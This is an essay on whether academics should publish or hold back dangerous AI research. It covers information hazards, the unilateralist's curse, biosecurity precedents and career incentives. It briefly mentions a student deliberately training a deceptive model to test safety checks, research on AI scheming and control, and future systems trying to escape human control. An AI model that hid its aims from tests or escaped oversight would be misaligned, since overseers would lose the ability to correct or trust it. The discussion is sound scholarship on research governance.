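Defenders of open inquiry can also reply that it protects the people who worry most about AI. Suppose a doctoral student trains a small model to hide its aims, to find out whether safety tests would catch it. The developer of the tests may dislike the result, an official may call it alarmist, and a committee looking for dangerous research might stop this project first, because the student has deliberately made a deceptive model. Academic freedom protects the student from all of them. It also protects the student's critics, whom the student should welcome. John Stuart Mill argued that people hold an unchallenged opinion as a mere prejudice, with little grasp of the reasons for it, and this can happen to opinions about human extinction too.

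Academic freedom does not, however, oblige scholars to take their colleagues' work seriously. Polanyi thought scientists had to reject implausible work or cranks would swamp the journals. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that, if correct, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. Other physicists could find no fault in the experiments, but they did not believe the results and did not try to repeat them. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing, although he accepted that the same habit would sometimes suppress original research of great merit. A scholar who warns that AI could end human life is free to publish the warning, but colleagues may ignore it as physicists ignored Rayleigh's results.

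## The case for restraint when knowledge is dangerous

Even strong defenders of open inquiry have accepted some secrecy, as Vannevar Bush did for part of America's wartime research. Advocates of restraint build on such exceptions, arguing that scientists should sometimes delay publishing a result, share it only with people who need it, or not look for it at all. This is hard because researchers usually have to judge the danger before anyone has been hurt, and often while they badly want to see how the work turns out.

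### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) sorted the dangers of spreading true information into types. Open criticism, which Merton called organised scepticism, is good at removing errors, but it would not remove a correct recipe for a weapon because the recipe contains no errors to find.

Some of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply directly to AI. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Model weights are the nearest equivalent in AI. An idea hazard can arise without such details, sometimes just from showing that something can be done. A laboratory that announces a successful method but withholds the code has therefore still told its rivals which method to pursue.

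An attention hazard arises when somebody points out a dangerous possibility that is already public. Because there are so many ways to do harm, a paper that ranked the ways AI could help a terrorist would save the terrorist a long search. This is awkward for scholars of catastrophe, and Bostrom accepted that thinking about threats to human survival might do more harm than good, though he expected it to reduce the danger on balance.

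Avoiding dangerous topics has risks too. Serious academics may fear looking foolish if they study a topic that attracts cranks, and so leave important questions to less able people. Bostrom called this a signalling hazard. If general AI is such a topic, a norm of caution could make the problem worse by giving scholars a respectable reason to avoid it.

The case for restraint applies less clearly to general AI, because the danger would come mainly from what the system could do, not from what a reader could learn. Bostrom classed this danger as a "development hazard", in which progress in a field creates harmful capabilities even when there is no particular enemy. AI researchers may draw on neuroscience, probability theory and the physics of computer chips, so it is hard to say whose curiosity to restrain.

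Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge may be so large that society still invests too little in it. He did not conclude that governments should censor science. Suppression can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

He ended by describing two opposite policies without choosing between them. Universities could give up their automatic devotion to truth and ask which fields to promote, leave alone or even impede. They would need outsiders to help, since scholars tend to favour their own fields. Or they could keep inquiry free despite the harm it can do, on the grounds that norms of honesty are fragile and convenient exceptions would weaken them.

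### Harm to people outside the laboratory

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher used John Stuart Mill's principles to argue against some kinds of inquiry. Mill valued free discussion largely because it helps people work out and pursue their own idea of a good life without preventing others from doing the same. His reasoning therefore counts against research that makes it harder for other people to live as they choose.

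Kitcher's examples were studies of whether women or racial minorities are naturally less suited to certain positions. He supposed that evidence for the claim would revive old prejudices and cause the group to lose help and opportunities, while evidence against it would hardly improve their lives. He also supposed the question was so hard that a careful judge would still give the claim a probability of about one half, while a biased public would treat it as almost certain. In those conditions the group can expect to lose from the research and has no prospect of gaining, so Kitcher concluded that scientists ought not to do it.

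He nevertheless opposed a ban, and doubted that withdrawing public money would work better. People would assume that officials were hiding an unpleasant truth, and the researchers could present themselves as heirs of Galileo. He also did not expect scientists to restrain themselves. Those drawn to the subject would find reasons why the argument did not apply to them, for instance that their new methods avoided the old mistakes.

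In *Two Millian Arguments*, Eigi (2012) proposes more criticism instead of less research. She follows the philosopher Helen Longino, who thinks scientists achieve objectivity by exposing their assumptions to people who do not share them. If a research community ignores relevant criticism, others can refuse to accept its claims as knowledge. Criticism is a good answer to bad science about race, but it does not help with a weapon design, which is dangerous because it is correct.

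Kitcher was writing about injustice, not catastrophe, and his conditions do not transfer neatly to general AI, but his moral claim does. He thought the duty to protect disadvantaged people from foreseeable harm was far less controversial than any duty to seek the truth, and it is hard to see why people facing death from somebody else's experiment should have a weaker claim to protection. His objection that bans can confirm people's prejudices also loses some of its force, because refusing to release a model that could help design a virus would not have that effect.

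However, Kitcher's rule would probably restrain very little AI research. He wanted scientists to abandon an inquiry only when it was clear that it would do harm, and to give free inquiry the benefit of any doubt. Nobody can clearly show that a particular AI project will cause a catastrophe. Bostrom, by contrast, held that threats to human survival can deserve substantial concern even if unlikely and remote. People who agree that inquiry has limits can therefore disagree about almost every project, because they differ over how much proof of danger to require.

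### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that 20 teams independently discover a method that would do more harm than good if it became public. All of them want to do the right thing, and each has only a 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe. The chance that any one team holds back is 95%. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that somebody publishes. For N teams, each with a probability p of making this mistake, the general formula is:

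P(someone publishes) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When any member of a group can act alone, whether the group acts depends on its most optimistic member, not its average one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each agent estimates the true value of an action with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. No agent is selfish, and the errors are as likely to be too low as too high, yet the group as a whole acts too often. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single agent will mistakenly act about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

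Good judgement alone is a hard way to reduce the risk. To bring the risk for 20 teams down from 64% to 5%, each team would have to cut its error rate from one in 20 to about one in 390. Competition makes errors more likely. If the fear of losing credit to a rival doubled each team's error rate to 10%, the chance that at least one team published would rise to 88%.

The calculation assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent. If all 20 rely on the same faulty safety test, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that someone publishes falls to 5%. If they fall into four groups whose members always agree, the chance is about 19%. But shared errors make consultation much less useful. With independent judgements, the chance that a majority of the 20 would wrongly vote to publish is below one in a billion. When everyone has the same blind spot, it is 5%, and voting makes the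 teams more confident but no more accurate. Researchers who trained in the same few laboratories and read the same papers may be closer to this case than they realise.

The curse can also help by protecting society against excessive caution. Suppose the method is beneficial, but the teams are so timid that each has an 80% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous. There is still a 99% chance that at least one will publish, whereas a majority vote would almost certainly have blocked publication. The opposite problem arises when every member of a group has a veto. If 20 reviewers each have a 5% chance of objecting to a beneficial paper by mistake, there is a 64% chance that at least one will block it.

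Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could share their evidence, although with a dangerous discovery, whether to share may be what is in dispute. They could demand a higher estimate of the benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, while each of four agents should wait for an estimate one standard deviation higher. Or they could keep their own opinions but accept the group's decision. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, and in the example above it would cut the risk from 64% to 5%.

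Deciding who belongs to the group is harder. A vote among those able to act would leave out the people the action affects, as well as anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the work too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues raise this as a general worry, and it seems serious for general AI. Scientists who consider the technology a threat have a reason not to build it, so a poll of its builders may underrepresent them.

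History gives the principle only mixed support. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks began much of what people now see as progress, and that a rule of conformity might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which exposed the hopelessness of the American war in Vietnam. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, makes this concession central to its case. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the successes may be easier to remember, and that scholars in earlier centuries probably deferred too much to authority and so benefited from some extra boldness. Modern science rewards being original and first with honours and prizes. If those rewards have removed the old timidity, the extra boldness that the curse produces now corrects less and does more harm.

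### Two precedents from biology

Biologists have tried restraint both before experiments and after them. In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. As Bostrom and colleagues note, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, where the participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Most experiments could go ahead if the laboratory's precautions matched the estimated risk, but the participants thought a few were still too dangerous. The American government issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

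The feared disasters did not happen, and many scientists now remember Asilomar as a model of responsible conduct. The outcome does not show whether the precautions worked or the danger was always small. Critics object that the scientists kept the decisions largely to themselves and left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings out of the discussion. But the pause delayed the work by about seven months, and it is one of the few clear cases where researchers stopped promising work before anybody had been hurt.

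The dispute over H5N1 bird flu research began after the experiments were complete. By 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each made a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. One virus was an altered H5N1, and the other was a hybrid carrying an altered H5N1 gene. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. In December 2011, an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the work.

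In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. They appeared in full in May and June, so the board's restriction delayed the details by roughly half a year. Flu researchers had separately agreed in January to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

Scientists still disagree about whether that was the right result. Supporters say that knowing the mutations helps health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics, including the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, doubt that the benefits of such experiments justify the risk of an accident. The American government suspended funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017, and an executive order in May 2025 again paused funding for research the government considered dangerous. Some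 people now propose biology's system of review as a model for AI.

Restraint was easier at Asilomar than it was with the flu papers, because Berg's group could describe particular experiments that nobody needed to do that year. By the time the advisory board saw the flu papers, the viruses existed, two teams had a lot of credit at stake, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference.

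### "Technically sweet"

The case for restraint depends on researchers stopping to think at the right moment. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, explained in 1954 why they might not. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he told a government hearing, and you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He was talking about why his attitude to the hydrogen bomb had changed. In 1949 he had opposed a crash programme to build it, partly on moral grounds. His resistance faded after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a far better design in 1951, which made the weapon a more interesting problem but no less destructive.

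Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, echoed the remark in 2015. At a meeting in London, he told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use advanced AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton replied, according to the *New Yorker*, that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

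Hinton's case is better evidence about curiosity than anything in the survey of general AI projects. He had thought about the harm, expected it, and carried on because he wanted to know. But the harm he described was mainly misuse by governments, and he thought human-level AI was many decades away. When he left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, he told the *New York Times* that he had once expected machines to become smarter than people in "30 to 50 years or even longer" but no longer thought so.

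Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, changed his mind at about the same time. He too had thought that human-level AI was decades away or more, until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He had come across the arguments about catastrophe years earlier, but he says they were easy to ignore because researchers like to feel that their work does good.

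Hinton continued out of curiosity, the danger seemed less urgent to both men because it seemed distant, and Bengio's wish to think well of his work discouraged him from examining it. All three explanations come from two famous scientists looking back, so they cannot show what most academics think. But they suggest that a researcher can know the arguments for years without acting on them. Bostrom suggests that physicists could also have avoided their early innocence about their work, since one of them, Leo Szilard, had seen as early as 1933 where it might lead.

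### How open should AI research be?

AI researchers began to discuss these problems more systematically in the late 2010s. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) drew on a workshop in Oxford with experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors, some of them OpenAI staff, came from universities, research institutes, companies and advocacy groups. They wanted researchers to take possible misuse into account when choosing what to work on, and to contact the people concerned when they could foresee a harmful application.

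On openness, Brundage and colleagues suggested assessing risks before publication in technical areas of special concern. They also suggested sharing arrangements that favour safety and security, and central access licensing, in which a developer keeps control of a system and licenses people to use it. The following year, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing similar concerns.

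Brundage and colleagues offered their proposals as ideas to explore, not as rules, and did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. They wanted to prevent misuse partly because it might delay the benefits of AI. They considered only technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, and they set aside accidents and races in which competing developers neglect safety. Their case for restraint therefore concerns people who intend harm, and a different argument is needed to justify restraint because of the risk of losing control of general AI.

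Bostrom made much of the case for restraint in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be good in the near term, since more people could use existing methods at little cost. He worried about the final stage before machines surpassed people. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, the leading developers will be close together. Suppose making a system safe takes six months of extra work once the rest is finished. A developer with a year's lead can stop and do the work, but one with a month's lead would have to let somebody less careful go first. A safety measure that made the system slower would create the same problem.

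Bostrom did not recommend general secrecy. He regarded openness about safety techniques as clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. He also thought outsiders might contribute more to safety than to performance. Developers soon find out if a system performs badly, but can deceive themselves about its safety for much longer. Academics are well placed to be those outsiders.

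If highly advanced AI is far off, researchers have little reason to hold back, because whatever they publish now will have spread widely by the time it matters. Bostrom considered a policy of starting open and closing later, but noticed that it would undermine one attraction of openness, which is that it commits developers to sharing the benefits of advanced AI. Nobody can rely on that commitment if developers plan to drop it at the critical moment.

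### If careful researchers stop, others may not

One objection to restraint is that it leaves the discovery to people with fewer scruples. Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin raised this objection against Kitcher in 2007. As Eigi summarises it, if conscientious scientists gave up studying race and sex differences, the field might be left to researchers who believed in natural inferiority. Kitcher replied that in some cases nobody would take up the abandoned work, and that in others conscientious scientists could expose its errors. Only the first reply helps much with dangerous technology, because critics cannot refute a system that works.

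Withholding an AI result sometimes achieves little. When many teams are weeks away from the same result, a team that doesn't publish loses the credit and the chance to release a defence alongside the discovery, while barely delaying the others. But when only a few groups have the money or skill to repeat the work, withholding it may delay others by years.

The belief that a rival is close behind can also be wrong. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he told other scientists after war broke out because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this started the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. Richard Feynman stayed, and Bostrom reports that he still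 thought he had been right to join, but believed he had failed morally by not reconsidering once it was clear that Germany could be defeated without the bomb.

The objection also leaves out that many less careful groups would rather copy methods than discover them, and every published algorithm or set of weights saves them work. A careful team that publishes everything to stay ahead of reckless rivals may therefore be helping them catch up. Bostrom argued that once enough competitors are near the front, at least one will probably be willing to proceed without adequate safeguards. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and openness makes it worse by adding competitors.

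Hinton told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He may have been right. But if 20 teams each reason this way, all of them will go ahead, even if every one would have preferred that nobody did. No team can solve that problem alone. The scientists who stopped their experiments in 1974 could do so partly because they had asked their competitors to stop too.

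## The case that careers and funding explain what academics do

An academic who holds back an AI result usually cannot count on rivals to do the same, and one of them may publish first. Some observers therefore think careers and funding explain academics' behaviour better than any belief about openness or restraint. Munger's *Saving Academics from Themselves* (2026) describes a fiercely competitive job market at odds with science's ideals of sharing and seeking the truth. He points out that a bad study that goes viral still counts towards tenure.

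The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when people do several tasks and only some are easy to measure, rewarding those draws effort away from the rest. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) applies this to science, where papers are easy to count. Care about hazards is very hard to measure, because nobody can observe the disasters it prevents.

Career incentives can shape research without anyone being cynical. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath argued in 2016 that if researchers from the laboratories that publish most also get most of the jobs, those laboratories' methods will spread, even if the methods are worse and nobody is cheating. In the same way, a field could lose the habit of weighing harm because researchers who took the time to do so were less likely to get jobs.

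### From doctoral student to laboratory head

Munger estimates that a doctorate takes about six years, so a student who spends six months on a project that yields no paper has used a twelfth of that time. Supervisors judge the student first, followed by conference reviewers and then hiring committees, which rely on publications and letters of recommendation. According to *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026), recruiters have long treated strong publications as evidence that a candidate understands the subject deeply. Most students have little room for setbacks. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), from a blog by two theoretical computer scientists, predicted that the strongest students in their field would still find good positions but that the next tier might struggle more than before.

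*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) quotes young mathematicians who were already making this kind of calculation. One was deterred from at least two projects by the fear of spending two months on a problem that an AI system would then solve at once. A doctoral student who avoided AI worried that students who used it had more publications and so looked better to employers. A few comments from another field cannot show how common such worries are. But a student considering a slow project on AI catastrophe has the same reasons to hesitate, and may also doubt that any conference will accept the paper.

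Young researchers sometimes get around this by disguising what they care about. In an interview for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), an academic who had worked on social problems early on recalled having nowhere to publish the field work, and so writing a conventional paper about a method to "smuggle" it in as an application. A researcher worried about catastrophe could do the same, but would then spend most of their effort on the method.

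An untenured professor has another six to eight years to satisfy senior colleagues, the outside experts who write letters, and a dean. In *How Will We Judge*, Fortnow (2026) repeats the saying that "Deans can't read but they can count", and adds that computer scientists too often count papers as well. He has seen a large increase in papers that are barely good enough for a conference to accept. When he chaired a department, he asked each job candidate to submit one paper so that the committee could read it, but he is not sure the committee always did.

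Professors at this stage also need grants to pay students, and without students they will have few papers to show. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* cites a 2016 experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. The proposals were not about AI, but a plan to study how future AI systems might escape human control would be similarly unusual, and few evaluators would know the subject well.

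The career explanation is weakest for tenured professors, who can have an unproductive year without losing their jobs. Colleagues and funders still judge their work, but they risk only less recognition or a smaller grant. Hinton and Bengio were secure and famous long before they warned the public about catastrophe. In an open letter to AI researchers in October 2026, Bengio attributed his earlier neglect of the danger to his wish to keep doing work he loved. People who mainly wanted money would have chosen other careers, since academics, as Munger observes, give up a good deal of it for a job in which nobody can tell them what to do after tenure.

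Careers may still explain part of what tenured professors do. These professors have spent 12 years or more learning which questions lead to papers, and many of the people who preferred other questions have left the profession.

The head of a large laboratory usually has tenure, but the students and postdoctoral researchers there do not. If the head delays publishing a result for a year, a student may reach the job market without a main paper. Funders look at what the laboratory produced with its last grant, and prospective students look at where its graduates found work. A professor who would accept a risk to their own career may therefore be reluctant to delay publication when it could also harm the careers of others in the laboratory.

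### What a delay could cost

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a doctoral student has a result ready to publish and that rivals are likely to reach it at a steady rate of 10% a month. The student wants to spend six months finding out whether the result is dangerous. The chance that a rival gets there within t months is:

P(a rival is first) = 1 − e^(−0.1t)

For a six-month delay, the risk is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. For a one-month review it would be about 10%, and for a two-week review about 5%. If AI tools doubled the rivals' speed, the six-month risk would rise to 70%. A student who needed three such papers, and delayed each by six months, would have about a 17% chance of being first with all of them, assuming the three races were independent.

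These numbers are invented. In real races, a runner-up can often still publish and get some of the credit, and an obscure project may have no rivals at all. But the student bears nearly all the disadvantages of waiting, while the benefits go to strangers who will probably never know that the student waited.

How much a team loses by waiting also depends on whether other teams wait. If every team had to go through the same six-month review, whoever finished first would still publish first. A student near the end of a doctorate would lose time, but nobody would lose priority. A journal could also protect the priority of a single team that waits, by dating its claim from the day it submitted the result in confidence. The race for priority therefore explains well why individuals rush, but it is a poor argument against a rule that applies to everyone.

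### Attempts to stop counting papers

AI has made papers much quicker to write, and some academic conferences have responded by limiting how many each author can submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author at most five submissions for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the 2025 and 2026 meetings had about 800 submissions each, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before. It limits authors to 20 papers each, or one if they have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field.

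Fortnow also quotes a statement from a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, such as by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that similar limits are already common in Europe, including at the main German and Dutch research funders. Only one or two of the jobs Huiberts had applied for asked for three papers, but every hiring committee Huiberts had served on did, and a candidate for a job with that limit gains nothing from a fourth.

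The organisers and the theory faculty were worried about quality and volume, not danger, but a three-paper limit would also affect decisions about withholding dangerous results. Withholding a minor result would do almost no harm to a researcher's career, but withholding one of their best three would do more harm than it does now. Dangerous results are often striking, so they may well be among those three. A withheld result could help its author only if the committee agreed to read it in confidence.

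STOC also tells authors to post each paper publicly before the submission deadline, so a reviewer who noticed a hazard would be too late to keep it private. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) suggests that the rule may lead some authors to hold work back, because they can no longer submit a preliminary result and extend it before anyone outside the review sees it. That delay would protect their lead but would not improve public safety. The post also warns that the five-paper cap may hurt students with an active supervisor, since a supervisor whose students write ten papers can be an author on only five.

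### What influential papers value

Influential papers give some idea of what a field rewards. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) studied 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Authors write for these conferences with the reviewers in mind. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by the qualities each sentence presented as desirable. Two readers labelled each paper in a 40% subset, and they agreed substantially on how far a paper discussed social needs and possible harm.

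Ninety-six of the papers valued performance, usually by showing a measurable improvement over earlier work. Seventy-seven valued novelty. Sixty-eight did not mention any need of society, and only four made a rigorous case that the research would help meet one. Ninety-eight did not mention possible harm, one mentioned it in passing, and one discussed it. Even papers on identifying people or swapping faces in images did not mention surveillance or deepfakes.

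The study shows that authors could write a very influential paper without discussing harm, but not why they left it out. A researcher with no interest in promotion might also write only about the field's own puzzles. The emphasis on beating earlier results looks more like competition than curiosity, but a better score is also a quick way to show that an idea works. Birhane and colleagues studied only successful papers, and they would have needed rejected ones as well to test whether reviewers punish authors who discuss harm. The papers also all date from before chatbots such as ChatGPT, when catastrophe seemed more remote to many researchers.

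Meeting the demand for performance is expensive. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a small interview study, all three participants who worked on language processing reported that reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models. One said that reviewers sometimes asked why an academic team had not used larger models that it could never have afforded. Participants who studied how people use computers, or who worked on systems and privacy, reported no such pressure. The rewards therefore differ even within computer science, and they seem to constrain researchers most in the area closest to today's general-purpose AI.

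### Company money, computers and departures

Companies can pay for the computers that universities lack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which companies made 87, academic institutions made one, and companies and universities made five together. The count is not exhaustive, because the research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand, using criteria such as technical advances and citations. Still, the gap is large enough that few academics will ever have to decide whether to build or release a leading system. They influence AI mostly through the methods they publish, the students they train and the criticism they offer.

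Many academics also work with companies. Birhane and colleagues found that 24% of the influential papers from 2008 and 2009 had an author at a company, compared with 55% of those from 2018 and 2019. Once they included funding, 79% of the later papers had a tie to a company and 81% had a tie to a university, so at least 60% had both. The student newspaper column *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility* (2026) describes a $125 million semiconductor centre that UCLA launched with Meta, Broadcom and three other companies. Some of UCLA's computer science laboratories also work with Amazon.

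A professor who depends on a company for money or computers has a reason not to annoy it. That could discourage criticism of the company's products, and perhaps of the whole attempt to build general AI. But the figures on funding and authorship show only that the ties exist. Neither Birhane and colleagues nor the UCLA column compared the conclusions of researchers who had company money with those of researchers who didn't. The academic projects in the 2020 survey showed no sign that military money had this effect, but there were few of them.

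Companies also hire professors. Zhang's *Top US Professors Leave en Masse to Join OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Giants*, a Chinese-language article based on reporting by *The Information*, names several who left or took leave in 2026. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. The main attraction was computing power. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply. He expected most colleagues who went on sabbatical to stay in industry, and thought it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to students with little equipment.

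Curiosity and self-interest are hard to separate when a professor moves to a company. The professor may want the salary, or may want to run experiments that no university can afford. Either way, work that would once have been published may stay private, and doctoral students lose a supervisor who could have taught them to question such work.

Chandar and Frazier (2026), scholars at Stanford and the University of Texas, explain their decision to stay in academia in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, and write about friends and colleagues who left. Company staff can use models months ahead of those available to the public, and Chandar and Frazier call the resulting concentration of expertise the "Silicon Tower". They warn that society could lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the companies build. Their decision shows that money and access do not persuade every scholar to leave,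 but two cases cannot show how many others would stay.

### Safety research as a career

If academics follow rewards, they should move towards safety when it starts to bring jobs and funding, and many of them have. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026. The share on AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. The classification used only titles and abstracts, and the count includes company researchers as well as academics.

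Other counts give different shares because they define safety differently. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 concerned safety, when the share at the three conferences was 1% or less. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, or about 12%, concerned safety and reliability. The LessWrong analysis put reliability in a separate category. Its trend is more informative than any single percentage because it applied one definition throughout.

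Safety papers can help a career by attracting citations and bringing researchers into contact with employers. ETO's *AI safety*, a set of figures from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, gives an average of 48 citations for safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author. Without the same average for other AI articles, this cannot show that safety work is cited more, but it does show that academics can work on safety and be cited. AI companies also publish safety research. In the LessWrong analysis, Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51, so a student who publishes in this area may well meet a future employer.

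Specialised grants are probably a smaller part of the explanation. About 5% of the safety papers (120 of roughly 2,300) acknowledged Open Philanthropy, by far the largest charitable funder in the analysis. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had links to the safety organisations or funders that the analysis tracked, but by 2026 only 150 of 954 did. The search missed some links, but most of the growth came from researchers outside these organisations and their funding networks. They may have joined because conferences had begun to accept such work, because they had become worried, or because new language models gave them something to experiment on. All three changes happened at about the same time.

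The topics of the safety papers fit the career explanation fairly well. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounted for 657 papers, and methods of training models to behave as intended accounted for 457. Another 584 dealt with defending models against hostile inputs (adversarial robustness) or attacking them to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Together these topics made up 73% of the safety papers. Only 34 papers were about scheming and deception by AI systems, and nine were about control, which means preventing harm even from a system that is trying to cause it.

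A doctoral student can finish a paper on interpretability in a few months, with a clear result that reviewers know how to judge. This is much harder when the question is whether a future system would try to escape. That may be why academics choose topics like interpretability, but there are other possible reasons. Understanding the inside of a model could be one of the best ways to find out whether it is deceiving people. Scheming and control are also newer subjects, and their researchers often publish outside the main conferences. Publishable topics can still be important, but the danger is that nobody works on the parts of the problem that do not make good papers.

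A comparison of the same researchers before and after tenure would be a better test. Tripodi and colleagues made one, but they measured output, novelty and citations, not attention to harm. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) developed a way to identify computer scientists' values from their abstracts, but left authors' seniority and funding for later work. Researchers could combine the two approaches and compare newly tenured AI professors with colleagues not yet tenured in the same year, to control for the general growth in safety research. If fear for their careers had been holding people back, the newly tenured should turn to catastrophic risk more often than the others. If they did not, habit, curiosity or an honest belief that the risk is small would be a more likely explanation.

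## The case for giving catastrophic risk little attention

A professor who still ignores catastrophic risk after winning tenure may have decided that the subject is not worth the time, since scholars have to ignore most claims. There are several reasons for ignoring warnings about general AI and extinction, and a scholar can accept one without the others, though people often treat them as one. Some consider the warnings too vague to test. Others expect AI to spread so slowly, through so many human institutions, that autonomous systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Others complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing and helps the companies that build it. Someone who finds the warnings untestable need not have a view on how fast AI will spread, and talk of extinction could be a distraction even if the danger were real.

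### Are the claims too vague to test?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should replace general AI with many specific goals, partly because a vague goal makes for bad science. If nobody has specified what general AI is, no experiment can refute a claim about it, and researchers can interpret almost any result afterwards as progress.

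Definitions of general AI vary a great deal. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, compared several of them, along with definitions of similar ideas. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Another test requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, and another requires it to go into an average American home and make coffee. Each reflects a judgement about which abilities matter, and a machine could pass one test and fail the others. A warning that "general AI" will threaten humanity could therefore mean several different things.

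The same criticism applies to promises that general AI will benefit humanity. It is weaker against warnings about particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, because researchers can test for those abilities without defining general AI.

The investor Marc Andreessen makes a more sweeping objection, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also sees a contradiction in a machine capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. There is no contradiction, because an agent can be very good at reaching a goal and still have the wrong goal, like the agent that went to the coin's old location. The demand for proof is harder to answer, and some specialists share it. One respondent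 to the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

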